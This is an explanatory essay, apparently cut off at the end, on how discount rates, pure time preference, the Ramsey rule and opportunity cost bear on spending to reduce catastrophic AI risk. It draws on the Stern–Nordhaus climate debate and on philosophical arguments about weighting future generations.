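# Discount rates for AI safety spending: time preference, opportunity cost and the return on AI capability

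## What a discount rate does and why AI safety spending depends on it

A discount rate is the percentage that someone takes off the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. Governments use discount rates to judge whether a railway or a flood barrier is worth building, and companies use them to choose between investments. Economists have argued for decades over the right rate for climate policy, where the costs come now and most of the benefits go to people not yet born.

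AI safety spending raises the same problem. It uses money or computing power this year to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The benefit is avoiding a disaster that might otherwise happen in three years or in thirty, along with everything people go on to enjoy as a result. Two people can agree on how likely the disaster is and how much the spending would help, but still disagree about whether to spend because they discount at different rates. They often also mean different things by "rate".

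### Present value and compounding

Discounting is compound interest run backwards. The economist Timothy Brennan (1995), in *Resources*, magazine, took $100 invested at 6 percent. It earns $6 in the first year and $6.36 in the second, because the first year's interest now earns interest too. After twelve years the sum is about $200, and after a hundred it is almost $34,000. In the other direction, $200 due in twelve years is worth $100 now, if 6 percent is the right rate. That $100 is the present value: the amount today that someone judges equal to a given later benefit at a given discount rate. The general formula is

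PV = B / (1 + r)^t

where B is the benefit, r the discount rate and t the number of years until the benefit arrives. The rates below are all "real", which means that inflation is already out of them.

Take a benefit of $1 million and vary the wait and the rate:

| Years until the benefit | Present value at 1.4% | At 2% | At 7% | 2% value divided by 7% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $933,000 | $906,000 | $713,000 | 1.3 |
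| 50 | $499,000 | $372,000 | $34,000 | 11 |
| 100 | $249,000 | $138,000 | $1,150 | 120 |

Over five years, the discount rate hardly matters. Raising it from 2 to 7 percent reduces the present value by about a fifth, and most estimates of what a safety project will achieve are much rougher than that. Over a hundred years, the same increase divides the present value by about 120, and the rate matters more than nearly everything else in the calculation. Discounting compounds, so each extra year increases the ratio between the two present values by about 5 percent.

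Much smaller differences in the rate can also reverse a decision if the benefit is far enough in the future. *Discounting 101* (Prest, 2020), an explainer from the research institute Resources for the Future, considers $1 spent on a wind farm that yields a benefit of $1,000 in 200 years. The benefit has a present value of $2.71 at a 3 percent discount rate, which justifies the $1 cost, but only 39 cents at 4 percent, which does not.

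### Four quantities that share a name

"The discount rate" can refer to at least four quantities, and much of the argument about discounting comes from people switching between them.

Pure time preference, usually written δ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, defines it using a policy that lowers well-being by one unit in this period and raises it in the next. With a pure time preference of δ, the later gain must be at least 1 + δ units for the policy to rank as high as doing nothing. At 1 percent a year, a loss of one unit today would need a gain of 2.7 units in a century to balance it, even if people then were no richer than people now. Whether a person's well-being matters less because of its date is an ethical question.

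Government economists usually use "discount rate" to mean a rate for consumption of goods and services, measured in money. It reflects how much extra consumption next year would make up for giving up a dollar of consumption now. The rate depends on both pure time preference and growth, because if people are richer later, an extra dollar will do less for them than for someone today. The Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, combines the two. So someone who weights future and present welfare equally can still consistently discount future dollars at a positive rate.

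A market return, by contrast, measures what the money would have earned in another investment. Brennan gives the example of an environmental programme that costs $100 now and brings $150 of benefits in twelve years. If other projects yield 6 percent, the same $100 would grow to $200 over that time and leave $50 more for the future. The programme is then the worse choice even for someone who cares about people twelve years from now as much as about people today. On this reading, the discount rate measures opportunity cost, which is what the money would have earned or achieved in its best alternative use.

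Market returns are easy to look up, but there are many of them, and each reflects several factors. Brennan lists the demand for loans, inflation, risk and pure time preference among the factors that determine an interest rate. The US Office of Management and Budget has recommended that agencies use both 3 and 7 percent in their analyses. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, explains that the lower figure represents the rate at which society would trade present for future consumption, and the higher one represents the return on investment. Market returns are also private returns, and Kelleher objects that they leave out an investment's effects on third parties. Those effects could be large for investment in AI.

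Finally, the hazard rate is the yearly probability of an event, such as extinction, that would end the stream of benefits. Growiec and Prettner (2025) show in *The Paradox of Doom* how this risk becomes a discount rate. If humanity faces a constant extinction risk M each year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − M)^t. A planner who cares equally about every year will still multiply the benefits of year t by that chance, which is nearly the same as discounting them at a rate of M. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, a benefit due in a century keeps 37 percent of its value, compared with 90 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent.

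In Growiec and Prettner's model, a purely selfish person discounts in the same way for the risk of their own death and the risk of human extinction, since either would end their consumption. But a family line whose births replace its deaths discounts only for the risk of extinction.

The hazard rate needs particular care in AI safety because the spending is meant to change the chance of human extinction. Someone planning a railway can treat that chance as fixed.

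Official rates often combine several of these quantities. The British government used an opportunity-cost rate before 2003, then discounted at 3.5 percent for more than twenty years. HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) breaks the 3.5 percent into 0.5 points for pure time preference, 2 points because people were expected to grow richer, and 1 point for catastrophic and systemic risks. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), by the academics the Treasury appointed to review the system, recommended keeping the 1 point but redefining it as a premium for the risk that a typical project's benefits rise and fall with the economy. The government has since lowered its headline rate to 3 percent, the University of York (2026) reported in November. Anyone who applies an official rate to AI safety spending also adopts these judgements, some of which may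 not fit.

### Safety spending as an investment

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models the investment in its simplest form. Society faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the main case. During the period, it can give up some consumption to pay for reducing that risk. The expected benefit is the fall in the probability of extinction multiplied by the present value of the years society enjoys if it survives. A higher discount rate lowers that present value. Halving the present value reduces the expected benefit as much as halving the reduction in risk.

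Much depends on whose later years count. Jones's main case is deliberately selfish, counting only people alive today, and the model's best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Adding future people equal in number to the present population raises it to 29.5 percent. Both figures depend on assumptions about the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending, which nobody knows well, but the gap between them gives some idea of how much the choice of beneficiaries matters. Actual spending is far below both. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, puts it close to zero percent of GDP, and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research budget.

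The discount rate affects how much it matters whether future generations are counted. Suppose that a catastrophe would come in ten years, and that avoiding it is worth $1 million in every year after that. Suppose also that people alive today benefit for the first thirty of those years, which is roughly what Jones assumes for a 40-year-old American. At 7 percent, their benefit has a present value of $6.3 million, and including all later generations raises the total only to $7.3 million. At 2 percent, the benefit to people alive today is $18.4 million and the total is $41 million.

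Someone who insists that future generations count but discounts at 7 percent has in practice left nearly all of them out. If only present people count, the rate matters far less than it does over centuries, though lowering it from 7 to 2 percent still almost triples the benefit to them. This is one reason why someone who expects a catastrophe soon and worries mainly about people now living need not be very concerned about the discount rate.

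### Three deciders and their alternatives

On the opportunity-cost reading there is no single discount rate for AI safety, because the money would do different things in different hands.

A government raises money by taxing or borrowing. One alternative to spending it on AI safety is to leave it in the private sector, and HM Treasury defines the opportunity-cost rate as the return expected on funds left there. Another is to spend it on a different public project, such as hospitals or pandemic preparedness. A government can also count benefits to all its citizens, including benefits that nobody could charge them for.

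For a donor, the main alternative to giving this year may be giving in a later year. Invested money grows, and a donor who waits may learn which safety projects work. But the catastrophe might happen first, others might already have funded the most useful projects, or it might be too late for those projects to help. The money could therefore do less good later even if it has grown. The donor needs to compare the good a dollar does now with the good that dollar and its earnings could do later.

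AI companies face the most immediate trade-off, much of it over computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a company's computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. In the paper's reference case, these take 45, 50 and 5 percent. Giving more to safety means giving less to one of the other two. Taking it from customers reduces their services immediately, while taking it from capability research delays better models and any revenue from them. Companies face this choice in practice. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", and notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years.

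The alternative, investing in AI capability, also attracts very large sums. Analysts expect the big US cloud companies to invest about $800 billion in 2026, though not all of it in AI, according to Goldman Sachs (2026). Companies commonly set a hurdle rate, the minimum return a project must promise to be funded. If the return on capability investment sets that minimum, safety research must promise a high return to be funded.

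Safety spending also has to meet a company's required return, even though the company receives only a small share of the benefits. The rest go to everyone else whose risk of catastrophe falls. Competition makes this worse. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones described the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down alone would change little and that it should keep racing. A company could therefore reject safety work that a government would consider worth the money, even if both gave future welfare the same weight.

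### The dispute

For some, the discount rate expresses how much the future matters. For others, it expresses what else the money could earn.

Brennan thought that both sides had a point, because "should we pay for this?" combines two questions: how much people today should give up for people later, and which use of the money would do later people the most good for a given sacrifice. The first is about obligation and the second is descriptive. Market returns can help answer only the second, since the fact that people discount the future at some rate does not show that they ought to. A donor might believe that a life in 2126 matters exactly as much as a life today and still pass over a safety project because they think the money would do more for the people of 2126 if it were invested first. That belief depends on what the investment would earn and who would eventually receive the proceeds,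 and it could be false. A donor who passes over the same project because 2126 is a long way off is making a moral claim, which no rate of return can support.

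## Whether later welfare should count for less

Suppose a government can prevent one death this year or one death in 2526, but not both. Each person will certainly die if nobody acts, and the two would live equally long and equally well if saved. A government with a positive rate of pure time preference (δ) would save the person alive today. If its rate were above about 0.14 percent a year, it would do so even if it could save two people in 2526 instead. The table shows how many later deaths count as much as one death now.

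| Years until the later deaths | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 145 | 1,710 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 21,000 | 2.9 million |

At δ = 1 percent, the government would rather save one person today than 144 people in 2526. This choice doesn't depend on growth, interest or the risk of extinction, so anyone who defends it has to do so on moral grounds.

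### The case for equal weight

Most moral philosophers think δ should be zero, and so did several of the economists who built the theory of discounting. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, after whom the Ramsey rule is named, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". The economist Kenneth Arrow quotes both in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995).

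These remarks rest on the principle that a moral judgement may treat people differently only because of properties that matter morally. Being richer might be such a property, but being born in 2400 does not seem to be. Arrow noted that rules on nuclear waste already come close to following this principle. They require the chance of a leak over ten thousand years to be very small, whereas even a modest discount rate would give almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away.

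Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the rate to the past in 2008. If welfare loses 5 percent of its worth with each year, then someone in 1600 was worth about 1.2 billion people in 2008. Anyone who really held that view should have been willing to burn that many people alive to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake. Yudkowsky thought people accept discounting partly because they are the ones at the favoured end of it. (The economist Robin Hanson replied with a point about what invested resources can earn, which is a matter of opportunity cost.)

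Applying the discount rate only to the future, as a defender of discounting can propose, leads to foreseeable regret. Suppose a government in 2026 can save 100 people in 2126 or 200 people in 2226. With δ at 1 percent, it will save the 100, since each death in 2226 counts for only 37 percent as much as one in 2126. People in 2226, who do not discount the past, will wish it had saved the 200. The government knows in 2026 that they will reach this view without needing any new information.

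How bad that is depends on whether a society is like a single person. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, thinks it is not. A person who holds two contradictory views is inconsistent, but the people of 2026 and 2226 are different people with different loyalties, so they can disagree without inconsistency. That seems right, and it makes the charge of irrationality much weaker, though it does nothing for the 200.

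The economist Tyler Cowen has a further argument against a positive δ. Suppose the same woman could live either in this century or in the next, perhaps because a clinic can implant a frozen embryo now or later. Her life would go slightly better in the next century, and nobody else would be affected, yet a positive δ can rank the later life as the worse outcome.

Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit gathered the arguments in "Against the social discount rate" (1992). Parfit had already argued that timing doesn't matter morally in itself, though it roughly correlates with facts that do. Cowen and Parfit examined the usual reasons for discounting one at a time. Where they found a good reason, they argued that people should account for it directly, because time is too crude a proxy for it. Three of their replies, on special relations, democracy and probability, bear on δ.

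### Obligations to people near us

Parents may put their own children before strangers, so perhaps the present generation may put its children before its grandchildren, and its grandchildren before people living in 2526.

Cowen and Parfit accepted that people may owe more to those close to them, but denied that this supports an ordinary discount rate. The concern owed to descendants falls with each generation, but only to the level everyone owes to strangers, whereas a constant δ keeps reducing the weight of their welfare for ever. They also thought that special relations do not excuse grave harms. Many people who think a government may favour its own citizens when it hands out benefits would still object if the United States moved nuclear tests from Nevada to the South Pacific, putting fewer Americans and more foreigners at risk.

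Mogensen defends what he calls "discounting for kinship" against both replies. He thinks relationships clearly do matter to the ethics of harm. Many people would turn a runaway trolley away from five strangers and onto one, but would think it much worse, perhaps forbidden, to do so if the one were their own child. He agrees with Parfit that the rate has to fall over time, but sees no problem in a society using a falling rate.

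He also proposes that nobody should value a distant descendant less than a stranger alive today, which limits how far the weight can fall. If people give welfare in 500 years the weight that a constant 1.5 percent implies, they must also be willing to put one of their own before 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen calls "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, the weight should never drop below about 1/500. At a constant δ of 1 percent, it would fall below that level after about 625 years and keep falling.

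Kinship also seems to justify favouring only one's own descendants. A Norwegian with no family in Bangladesh is as unrelated to Bangladeshis today as to those of 2200, and so has no reason of kinship to favour the earlier group. Mogensen replies that some decisions belong to the whole present generation, and everyone born later will be a descendant of that generation. He imagines two parents, strangers to each other, who together can save two of three drowning people. Two of the three are the parents' children, one each, and the third is unrelated to either parent. Neither parent has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the third person, but together they have most reason to save the two children.

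He thinks this shared perspective suits problems that need international coordination, such as AI risk. It is less clear that the perspective helps a single donor or company, which does not act for the whole world.

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, give a different reason for favouring people nearby in time. They describe miners trapped in two shafts, joined by a one-way tunnel from the first to the second. Miners in the first shaft can get help only from people in that shaft, while miners in the second can get help from people in either. If everyone should receive equal care, rescuers in the first shaft ought to favour the miners trapped there. Similarly, people alive now can get help only from each other, while people who live later can get help from both present and future people.

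This is a fair reason to leave many of the problems of 2200 to the people alive then. It does not apply to extinction, because if humanity dies out in 2040, nobody will be alive in 2200 to help anyone. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that their kind of time preference probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

### How much a generation would have to save

Arrow thought equal treatment of generations was a reasonable demand, but he still rejected δ = 0 because of the sacrifices it would require of earlier generations.

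His simplest case is a world that lasts for ever, where each generation has the same income in goods that spoil, so nobody can save. The first generation then gets a one-off chance to invest. For every $1,000 it gives up, its successors get an extra $1 a year for ever. With δ = 0, the later gains match the sacrifice after roughly a thousand years and then keep growing without limit. The first generation should therefore keep investing until it has almost nothing left, because each sacrifice loses a finite amount of welfare and brings an endless gain. A return of one cent a year would justify the same sacrifice. With δ at 1 percent, $1 a year for ever is worth only about $100 today, so giving up $1,000 for it is not worthwhile.

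No real investment looks like that, but Arrow thought a sound way of choosing should cope with any physically possible set of options, including unrealistic ones. He also considered an economy in which capital earns the same return every year. Ramsey had already shown that, with δ at zero, people in such an economy should save a share 1/η of their income, where η is the elasticity of marginal utility, or how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. Arrow cites estimates of η at 1.5 or less, which means saving two-thirds or more. A household with an income of $60,000 would live on $20,000 or less. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation", concluded that δ must be positive, and very tentatively put it at about 1 percent.

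It is not obvious that 1 percent is enough to fix the problem. In the same model, if capital earns a return R, the best share to save is

(R − δ) / (ηR)

With a return of 5 percent, this gives:

| δ | Share saved if η = 1.5 | If η = 2 | If η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| 2% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 3% | 27% | 20% | 13% |

With η at 1.5 and δ at Arrow's 1 percent, people still save more than half their income. Reducing that share to a third requires a δ of 2.5 percent, which makes one death now count as much as about 230,000 deaths 500 years from now. Doubling η to 3 also reduces the share to a third, without any pure time preference.

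This is one of the standard replies to Arrow. Mogensen, citing a 2017 survey by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, mentions a higher η and different assumptions about technical progress as ways to avoid extreme saving. If technology will make later people richer anyway, the present generation has less reason to save for them. A drawback of a high η is that it also implies rich people should give much more to poor people today. Still, the argument from saving depends heavily on an assumption about η that has nothing to do with time.

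Another reply is that people can value later welfare equally without being obliged to make every sacrifice that would protect it. Someone can believe that a death in 2526 is as bad as a death today and still deny that anyone must live on a third of their income to prevent it. Many people take this view of present-day poverty, believing that a stranger's child matters as much as their own but not that they must give away most of what they earn. The objection to sacrifice is, if anything, stronger between generations, because if growth continues, the beneficiaries will be richer than the people who make the sacrifice.

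Defenders of δ have an answer to this too. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that philosophers have attributed to economists a commitment that economists need not accept. As Mogensen explains, philosophers assume that an economist's formula for adding up welfare must measure value from no particular point of view. If the formula can also express what the present generation has reason to do, some partiality may belong in it.

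A constant δ would be an odd way to express that partiality, though. A limit on sacrifice depends on how much people have already given up, while δ discounts a cheap rescue in 2526 as steeply as an expensive one. Stating the limit separately seems clearer, and it shows that AI safety spending, at close to zero percent of GDP, is far below the limit. Arrow's fear of having to save two-thirds of income is therefore not a reason to oppose spending a little more on AI safety.

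### Ranking endless streams of welfare

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a more abstract argument. If humanity lasts forever and δ is zero, total future welfare is usually infinite. A world with one unit of welfare every year then has the same infinite total as a world with two, so a planner who compares totals cannot prefer the second. With δ at 1 percent, the totals are 101 and 202.

The planner could rank those two worlds without adding anything up, since the second is better in every year. Koopmans considered rankings of all endless streams of welfare and, as Arrow tells it, imposed two conditions. A stream that is better at some date and never worse must rank higher, and the ranking must be continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes to a stream cannot make its position jump. He showed that any ranking that meets both must favour earlier welfare to some degree. Koopmans did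 not much like this conclusion, and said he had an ethical preference for neutrality between generations.

One reply is that humanity will not last forever, so nobody has to rank endless streams of welfare. Some economists have instead kept equal treatment and given up continuity, a technical condition that conflicts with equal treatment and has less moral appeal.

For practical purposes, the best reply is probably the economist Partha Dasgupta's point that Koopmans's result requires only that δ be above zero. The theorem therefore gives no reason to choose 1 percent over a much smaller rate. A δ of 0.000001 percent a year would satisfy it, and at that rate one death now counts for as much as 1.000005 deaths in 500 years.

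### The preferences people show

People seem to discount their own future welfare, and researchers have extensively studied how they do it. One might think a democratic government should therefore do the same on their behalf.

Cowen and Parfit replied that whether a community is right to care less about later people is a separate question from whether its government should overrule it if it does. Democratic principles help answer only the second question. A voter deciding how much people in 2526 matter cannot find the answer by counting other voters' opinions.

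Kelleher makes a similar objection to economists who infer δ from what governments do. These economists take observed interest rates and growth rates, assume that governments have invested up to the point where the Ramsey rule holds, and solve for δ and η. At best, he writes, this shows what nations actually value. Philosophers can still ask what nations ought to value, and he finds the arguments for ignoring that question breezy or missing.

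The appeal to preferences is also much stronger within one life than between lives. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) gives the example of a basketball fan who cares more about the Knicks in 2022 than in 2030. This preference may be irrational, as may caring about the Knicks at all, but anyone who thinks that satisfying preferences is good in itself has some reason to respect it. Between generations, people alive now hold the preference for earlier benefits, but the losses fall on later people, who have no vote.

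The democratic argument still has some force for officials. If voters clearly want a positive δ, a civil servant may have a duty to use it, or at least may lack the authority to replace it with a private moral view. A donor spending their own money can't justify a positive δ this way.

### The chance that later people never exist

Many people who set pure time preference at zero still discount later welfare at a small positive rate. The economist Nicholas Stern, for example, used 0.1 percent a year in his review of climate change, solely to allow for the risk that humanity dies out. That annual risk would give humanity a 61 percent chance of surviving five centuries.

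Discounting for extinction risk differs from a mild pure time preference, though the two are easy to confuse because they go in the same place in the formula. If planners learned for certain that people would be alive in 2526, one who had used 0.1 percent only for extinction risk would now give those people full weight, while one who thought later welfare was worth less would go on discounting it at the same rate.

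Cowen and Parfit made the same distinction in their reply to the argument from probability. They agreed that predictions about the distant future are more likely to be wrong, and that less likely benefits should get less weight. But that does not show that a benefit which does happen matters less because it is far in the future. Doubt also does not always grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a constant rate may be a poor measure even of doubt.

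Beard and Kaczmarek regard part of this as a dispute about words. They would keep extinction risk in δ because it builds up over time, since humanity needs to go extinct only once to lose everything afterwards. But they include only the background risk that the decision does not affect. The risk that the decision creates or removes, which matters most for AI safety spending, has to count in full, along with all the welfare that would be lost.

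### What this settles for safety spending

Suppose safety spending prevents a catastrophe ten years from now, and we count the benefit in welfare instead of dollars. People enjoy one unit of welfare in every year that follows, until humanity ends for some other reason a thousand years from now. People alive today receive the first thirty units, and later generations receive the rest.

With δ at zero, the spending is worth 30 units to people alive today and 960 to later generations. Raising δ to 1 percent reduces the first figure to 23, a loss of about a fifth, and the second to 67, a loss of 93 percent. So pure time preference mainly weakens the case for protecting later generations. Even at 1 percent, they account for about three-quarters of the total. Excluding them almost entirely requires a much higher δ or a different view, such as that only people who already exist matter. Beard and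 Kaczmarek point out that on that view the natural discount rate would be the background death rate of individuals, about 0.8 percent a year.

The choice of δ does not affect how likely the catastrophe is or whether the safety work would succeed. It does affect the discount rate for money, but that rate also depends on growth.

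## The Ramsey rule and the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus

The Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, gives the discount rate for money, r, by adding a growth term, ηg, to the rate of pure time preference, δ. Beard and Kaczmarek note that Ramsey never wrote the rule in this form, but it follows from his 1928 theory of how much a country should save.

### From welfare to dollars

Suppose a planner can take a small amount of consumption, k, from people today and give people in year t one extra unit. The largest k worth giving up is what Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, calls the social discount factor for that year. To find it, the planner needs to know how much an extra unit is worth to people at different levels of consumption. Economists usually assume that someone who consumes c has utility

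u(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

or log c when η is 1. An extra unit then adds c^(−η) to utility. A 1 percent rise in consumption lowers that figure by about η percent, whether the person is rich or poor.

Now let consumption per person grow at a rate g, so that it reaches c · e^(gt) in year t, and let the planner weight welfare in year t by e^(−δt). (The exponentials mean that growth and discounting compound continuously, which keeps the algebra short.) The two sides of the trade are

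Welfare lost today = k · c^(−η)

Welfare gained in year t = e^(−δt) · (c · e^(gt))^(−η) = c^(−η) · e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

The planner breaks even when the two are equal. Today's consumption cancels out, leaving

k = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

So the present value of a later unit falls by δ + ηg for each year of delay, and that is the discount rate.

Growth is a reason to discount even when δ is zero, meaning that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. At 2 percent growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years. An extra dollar will then do half as much good as it does now if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. If people are getting poorer, an extra dollar does more good later. When consumption shrinks by 1 percent a year, η is 2 and δ is zero, the discount rate is minus 2 percent, so the planner should be willing to give up more than a dollar today to deliver a dollar later.

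Greaves points out that the standard model behind the Ramsey rule gives everyone alive at the same time the same consumption. But a flood in 2100 might mainly hurt people poorer than today's average taxpayer, and a rate based on average growth would undervalue protecting them. The derivation also assumes a small transfer that leaves the path of growth unchanged. Preventing human extinction would change that path greatly, so a planner has to add up the welfare of all the lives at stake and discount it at δ.

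### Inequality and risk in one number

The elasticity η reflects two attitudes at once, one of which is aversion to inequality. If one person consumes five times as much as another, an extra dollar does 5^η times as much good for the poorer person, or 5 times when η is 1, 25 times when it is 2 and 125 times when it is 3.

η also measures aversion to risk. Someone with an even chance of living on $25,000 or $100,000 a year would accept as little as $50,000 a year for sure instead if their η were 1, $40,000 if it were 2, and about $34,000 if it were 3. The same curve gives both sets of numbers, because both depend on how much more a dollar helps when people have less money.

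The formula uses η for aversion to both inequality and risk, though people might reasonably care a lot about one and little about the other. A higher η therefore has two opposite effects on policies for the distant future. Later generations will probably be richer, so aversion to inequality is a reason to spend less on them. But they might be much poorer, and aversion to risk is a reason to spend more on preventing that.

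### The two rates

In 2006 Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, published a review of climate change that the British government had commissioned. The review used a δ of 0.1 percent, to allow for the chance of human extinction, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent a year. The Ramsey rule then gives a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent.

The Stern Review called for immediate and deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, at a cost of about 1 percent of GDP a year. Most economists who had modelled the problem favoured small cuts at first and larger ones later. The best known, William Nordhaus, built the DICE model of the climate and the economy. In 2007 he used a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, which give a discount rate of 5.5 percent if growth is about 2 percent. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argued that Stern's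 conclusions depended decisively on a near-zero time discount rate combined with a particular utility function.

Martin Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, guessed that most economists would accept a "trio of twos" for δ, η and g. He noted that Stern and Nordhaus's dispute repeated one from the early 1990s between Nordhaus and William Cline, who had used a rate close to Stern's. The last column of the table shows how much it would be worth paying today to prevent a climate loss of $1 trillion a century from now.

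| | δ | η | g | r | Worth paying today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline (1992) | 0% | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5% | $226 billion |
| Stern (2006) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus (2007) | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2.9 billion |

The loss counts for about 53 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. Pure time preference explains only about a third of the gap between the two rates, though it got most of the attention. Raising Stern's δ to 1.5 percent and changing nothing else gives a rate of 2.8 percent, at which preventing the loss is worth $63 billion. Raising η to 2 as well gives 4.1 percent and $18 billion. The remaining drop to $4.7 billion comes from Nordhaus's assumption of faster growth.

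Weitzman reduced the policy question to whether the world should give up 1 percent of GDP now to avoid losing 5 percent of GDP in a hundred years. Economic growth makes the later loss bigger in dollars, but it also raises the discount rate. With η at 1 these two effects cancel, so a given share of GDP is discounted at only 0.1 percent a year. Each dollar spent then brings benefits worth about $4.50, compared with about 9 cents under the trio of twos.

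Stern's discount rate on money is 1.4 percent a year, so preventing a dollar of damage a century from now is worth about 25 cents. Quiggin, in *Discounting the future, yet again*, complained that journalists and even some economists had mistaken Stern's 0.1 percent rate of pure time preference for this rate, and so thought he wanted to spend a full dollar to prevent that damage.

The two rates led to very different carbon prices. A carbon price puts a figure on the harm that one more ton of emissions does, and many economists would charge emitters that amount as a tax. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, reported results that Nordhaus had supplied from an earlier version of DICE. That version used an η of 1, like Stern, but a δ that began at 3 percent and fell slowly over three centuries. It gave a price of $13 per ton of carbon, against $310 in Stern's main case. (Burning a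 ton of carbon produces about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so prices per ton of carbon dioxide are lower by that factor.)

With Nordhaus's own parameters, the 2007 version of DICE gave a carbon price of $35 for 2015. *Discounting, external effects, and the future of the planet*, from the CORE Econ textbook, compares this with a price of $360 that it says Stern recommended. But Nordhaus calculated the $360 figure by putting Stern's parameters into DICE.

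### Ethics or the market

Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about where the parameters should come from. Stern asked how much weight later people's welfare ought to have, chose δ accordingly, and accepted whatever discount rate followed. Nordhaus chose δ and η so that the Ramsey rule reproduced the returns people actually earn on capital. Economists call Stern's method prescriptive and Nordhaus's descriptive.

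Weitzman objected that the prescriptive method let Stern and Cline impose their own values on everyone else. He wrote that economists are supposed to distinguish their own taste for apples over oranges from other people's, and should at least try to infer δ from how people behave.

A market return cannot determine δ by itself, because the rule has two unknowns, δ and η. If capital earns 5.5 percent and growth is 2 percent, the return is consistent with a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, but also with a δ of 0.1 percent and an η of 2.7. Someone who accepts the second pair treats generations almost equally and still discounts money at Nordhaus's rate. It is therefore possible to agree with Stern about the moral status of later people without accepting his discount rate of 1.4 percent.

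It is also unclear which return to fit. Quiggin observed that high-grade bonds had paid only 1 or 2 percent after inflation, and thought that economists who called market rates high were thinking of the return on shares. The economist Richard Tol replied in the comments that bond yields were a poor guide at the time because China was buying huge amounts of US bonds.

Weitzman put the long-run return at about 1 percent on safe Treasury bills and 7 percent on shares. Shares should return more because they are riskier and tend to do badly when the economy does, but the theory behind the Ramsey rule cannot explain a gap of that size. With ordinary parameter values, it predicts 5.9 percent for the safe asset and 6 percent for shares. Weitzman calculated that matching both real returns would require a δ of 151 percent a year and an η of 150, values that nobody thinks describe anyone's preferences.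 If the model fails this badly on the behaviour it is meant to explain, the descriptive method has much less authority than its users claim. Weitzman made this point himself, though he was not convinced by Stern's choices either.

Quiggin gives another reason to be wary of applying ordinary high discount rates to disasters. He thinks the rates of 8 or 10 percent common in project appraisal give tolerable results only because they roughly correct for overstated benefits. Engineers who want to build something tend to overlook what might go wrong. With climate change, the unforeseen trouble comes mostly from doing nothing, so a high rate adds to the error.

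### Investing first and cutting later

Nordhaus took climate change seriously and wanted a rising price on carbon, but he disagreed with Stern about timing. According to Dasgupta, Nordhaus's position was that it would be fairer and more efficient to invest in machines, buildings and education now, to make economies more productive, and to spend heavily on the climate later.

A cut in emissions that costs $1 billion today and prevents $10 billion of damage in a century returns 2.3 percent a year. The benefit has a present value of $2.5 billion at Stern's rate, which justifies the cut, but only $47 million at Nordhaus's. If the same $1 billion could earn 5.5 percent a year for the whole century, it would grow to $211 billion, enough to compensate for the damage 21 times over. Even a planner with δ at zero should then prefer the investment, provided that someone actually invests the money and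 the proceeds reach the people who suffer the damage.

Plausible investments of this kind exist for moderate warming. Weitzman mentions air conditioners and sea walls, and says that spending on education and public health in poorer countries has often returned far more than 10 percent a year. Investments that would make up for the mass extinction of species are much harder to think of. Waiting can also remove the option of acting later. Weitzman reports that, at the 2007 pace of emissions, greenhouse gases would reach Stern's proposed ceiling of 550 parts per million within about half a century, after which the world would have little hope of holding warming to about 3°C.

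The invest-first policy is therefore strongest when the damage is gradual and money can repair it. It is poorly suited to an AI catastrophe that might come within a decade or two and kill the people the investment was meant to make richer.

### How much should a rich future get?

Dasgupta accepted the Stern Review's δ but objected to its η. He argued that setting η at 1 shows little concern for how well-being is distributed, and means spending huge amounts on later generations even if they will be much better off.

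To show how much saving Stern's two values would require, Dasgupta applied them to a simple economy where investment returns 4 percent. The saving formula from the discussion of Arrow gives (4 − 0.1) / (1 × 4), so people should save 97.5 percent of their income. Britain was saving about 15 percent. In this model, raising η to 2 lowers the figure to 49 percent, and η would have to be 6.5 to match Britain's actual rate.

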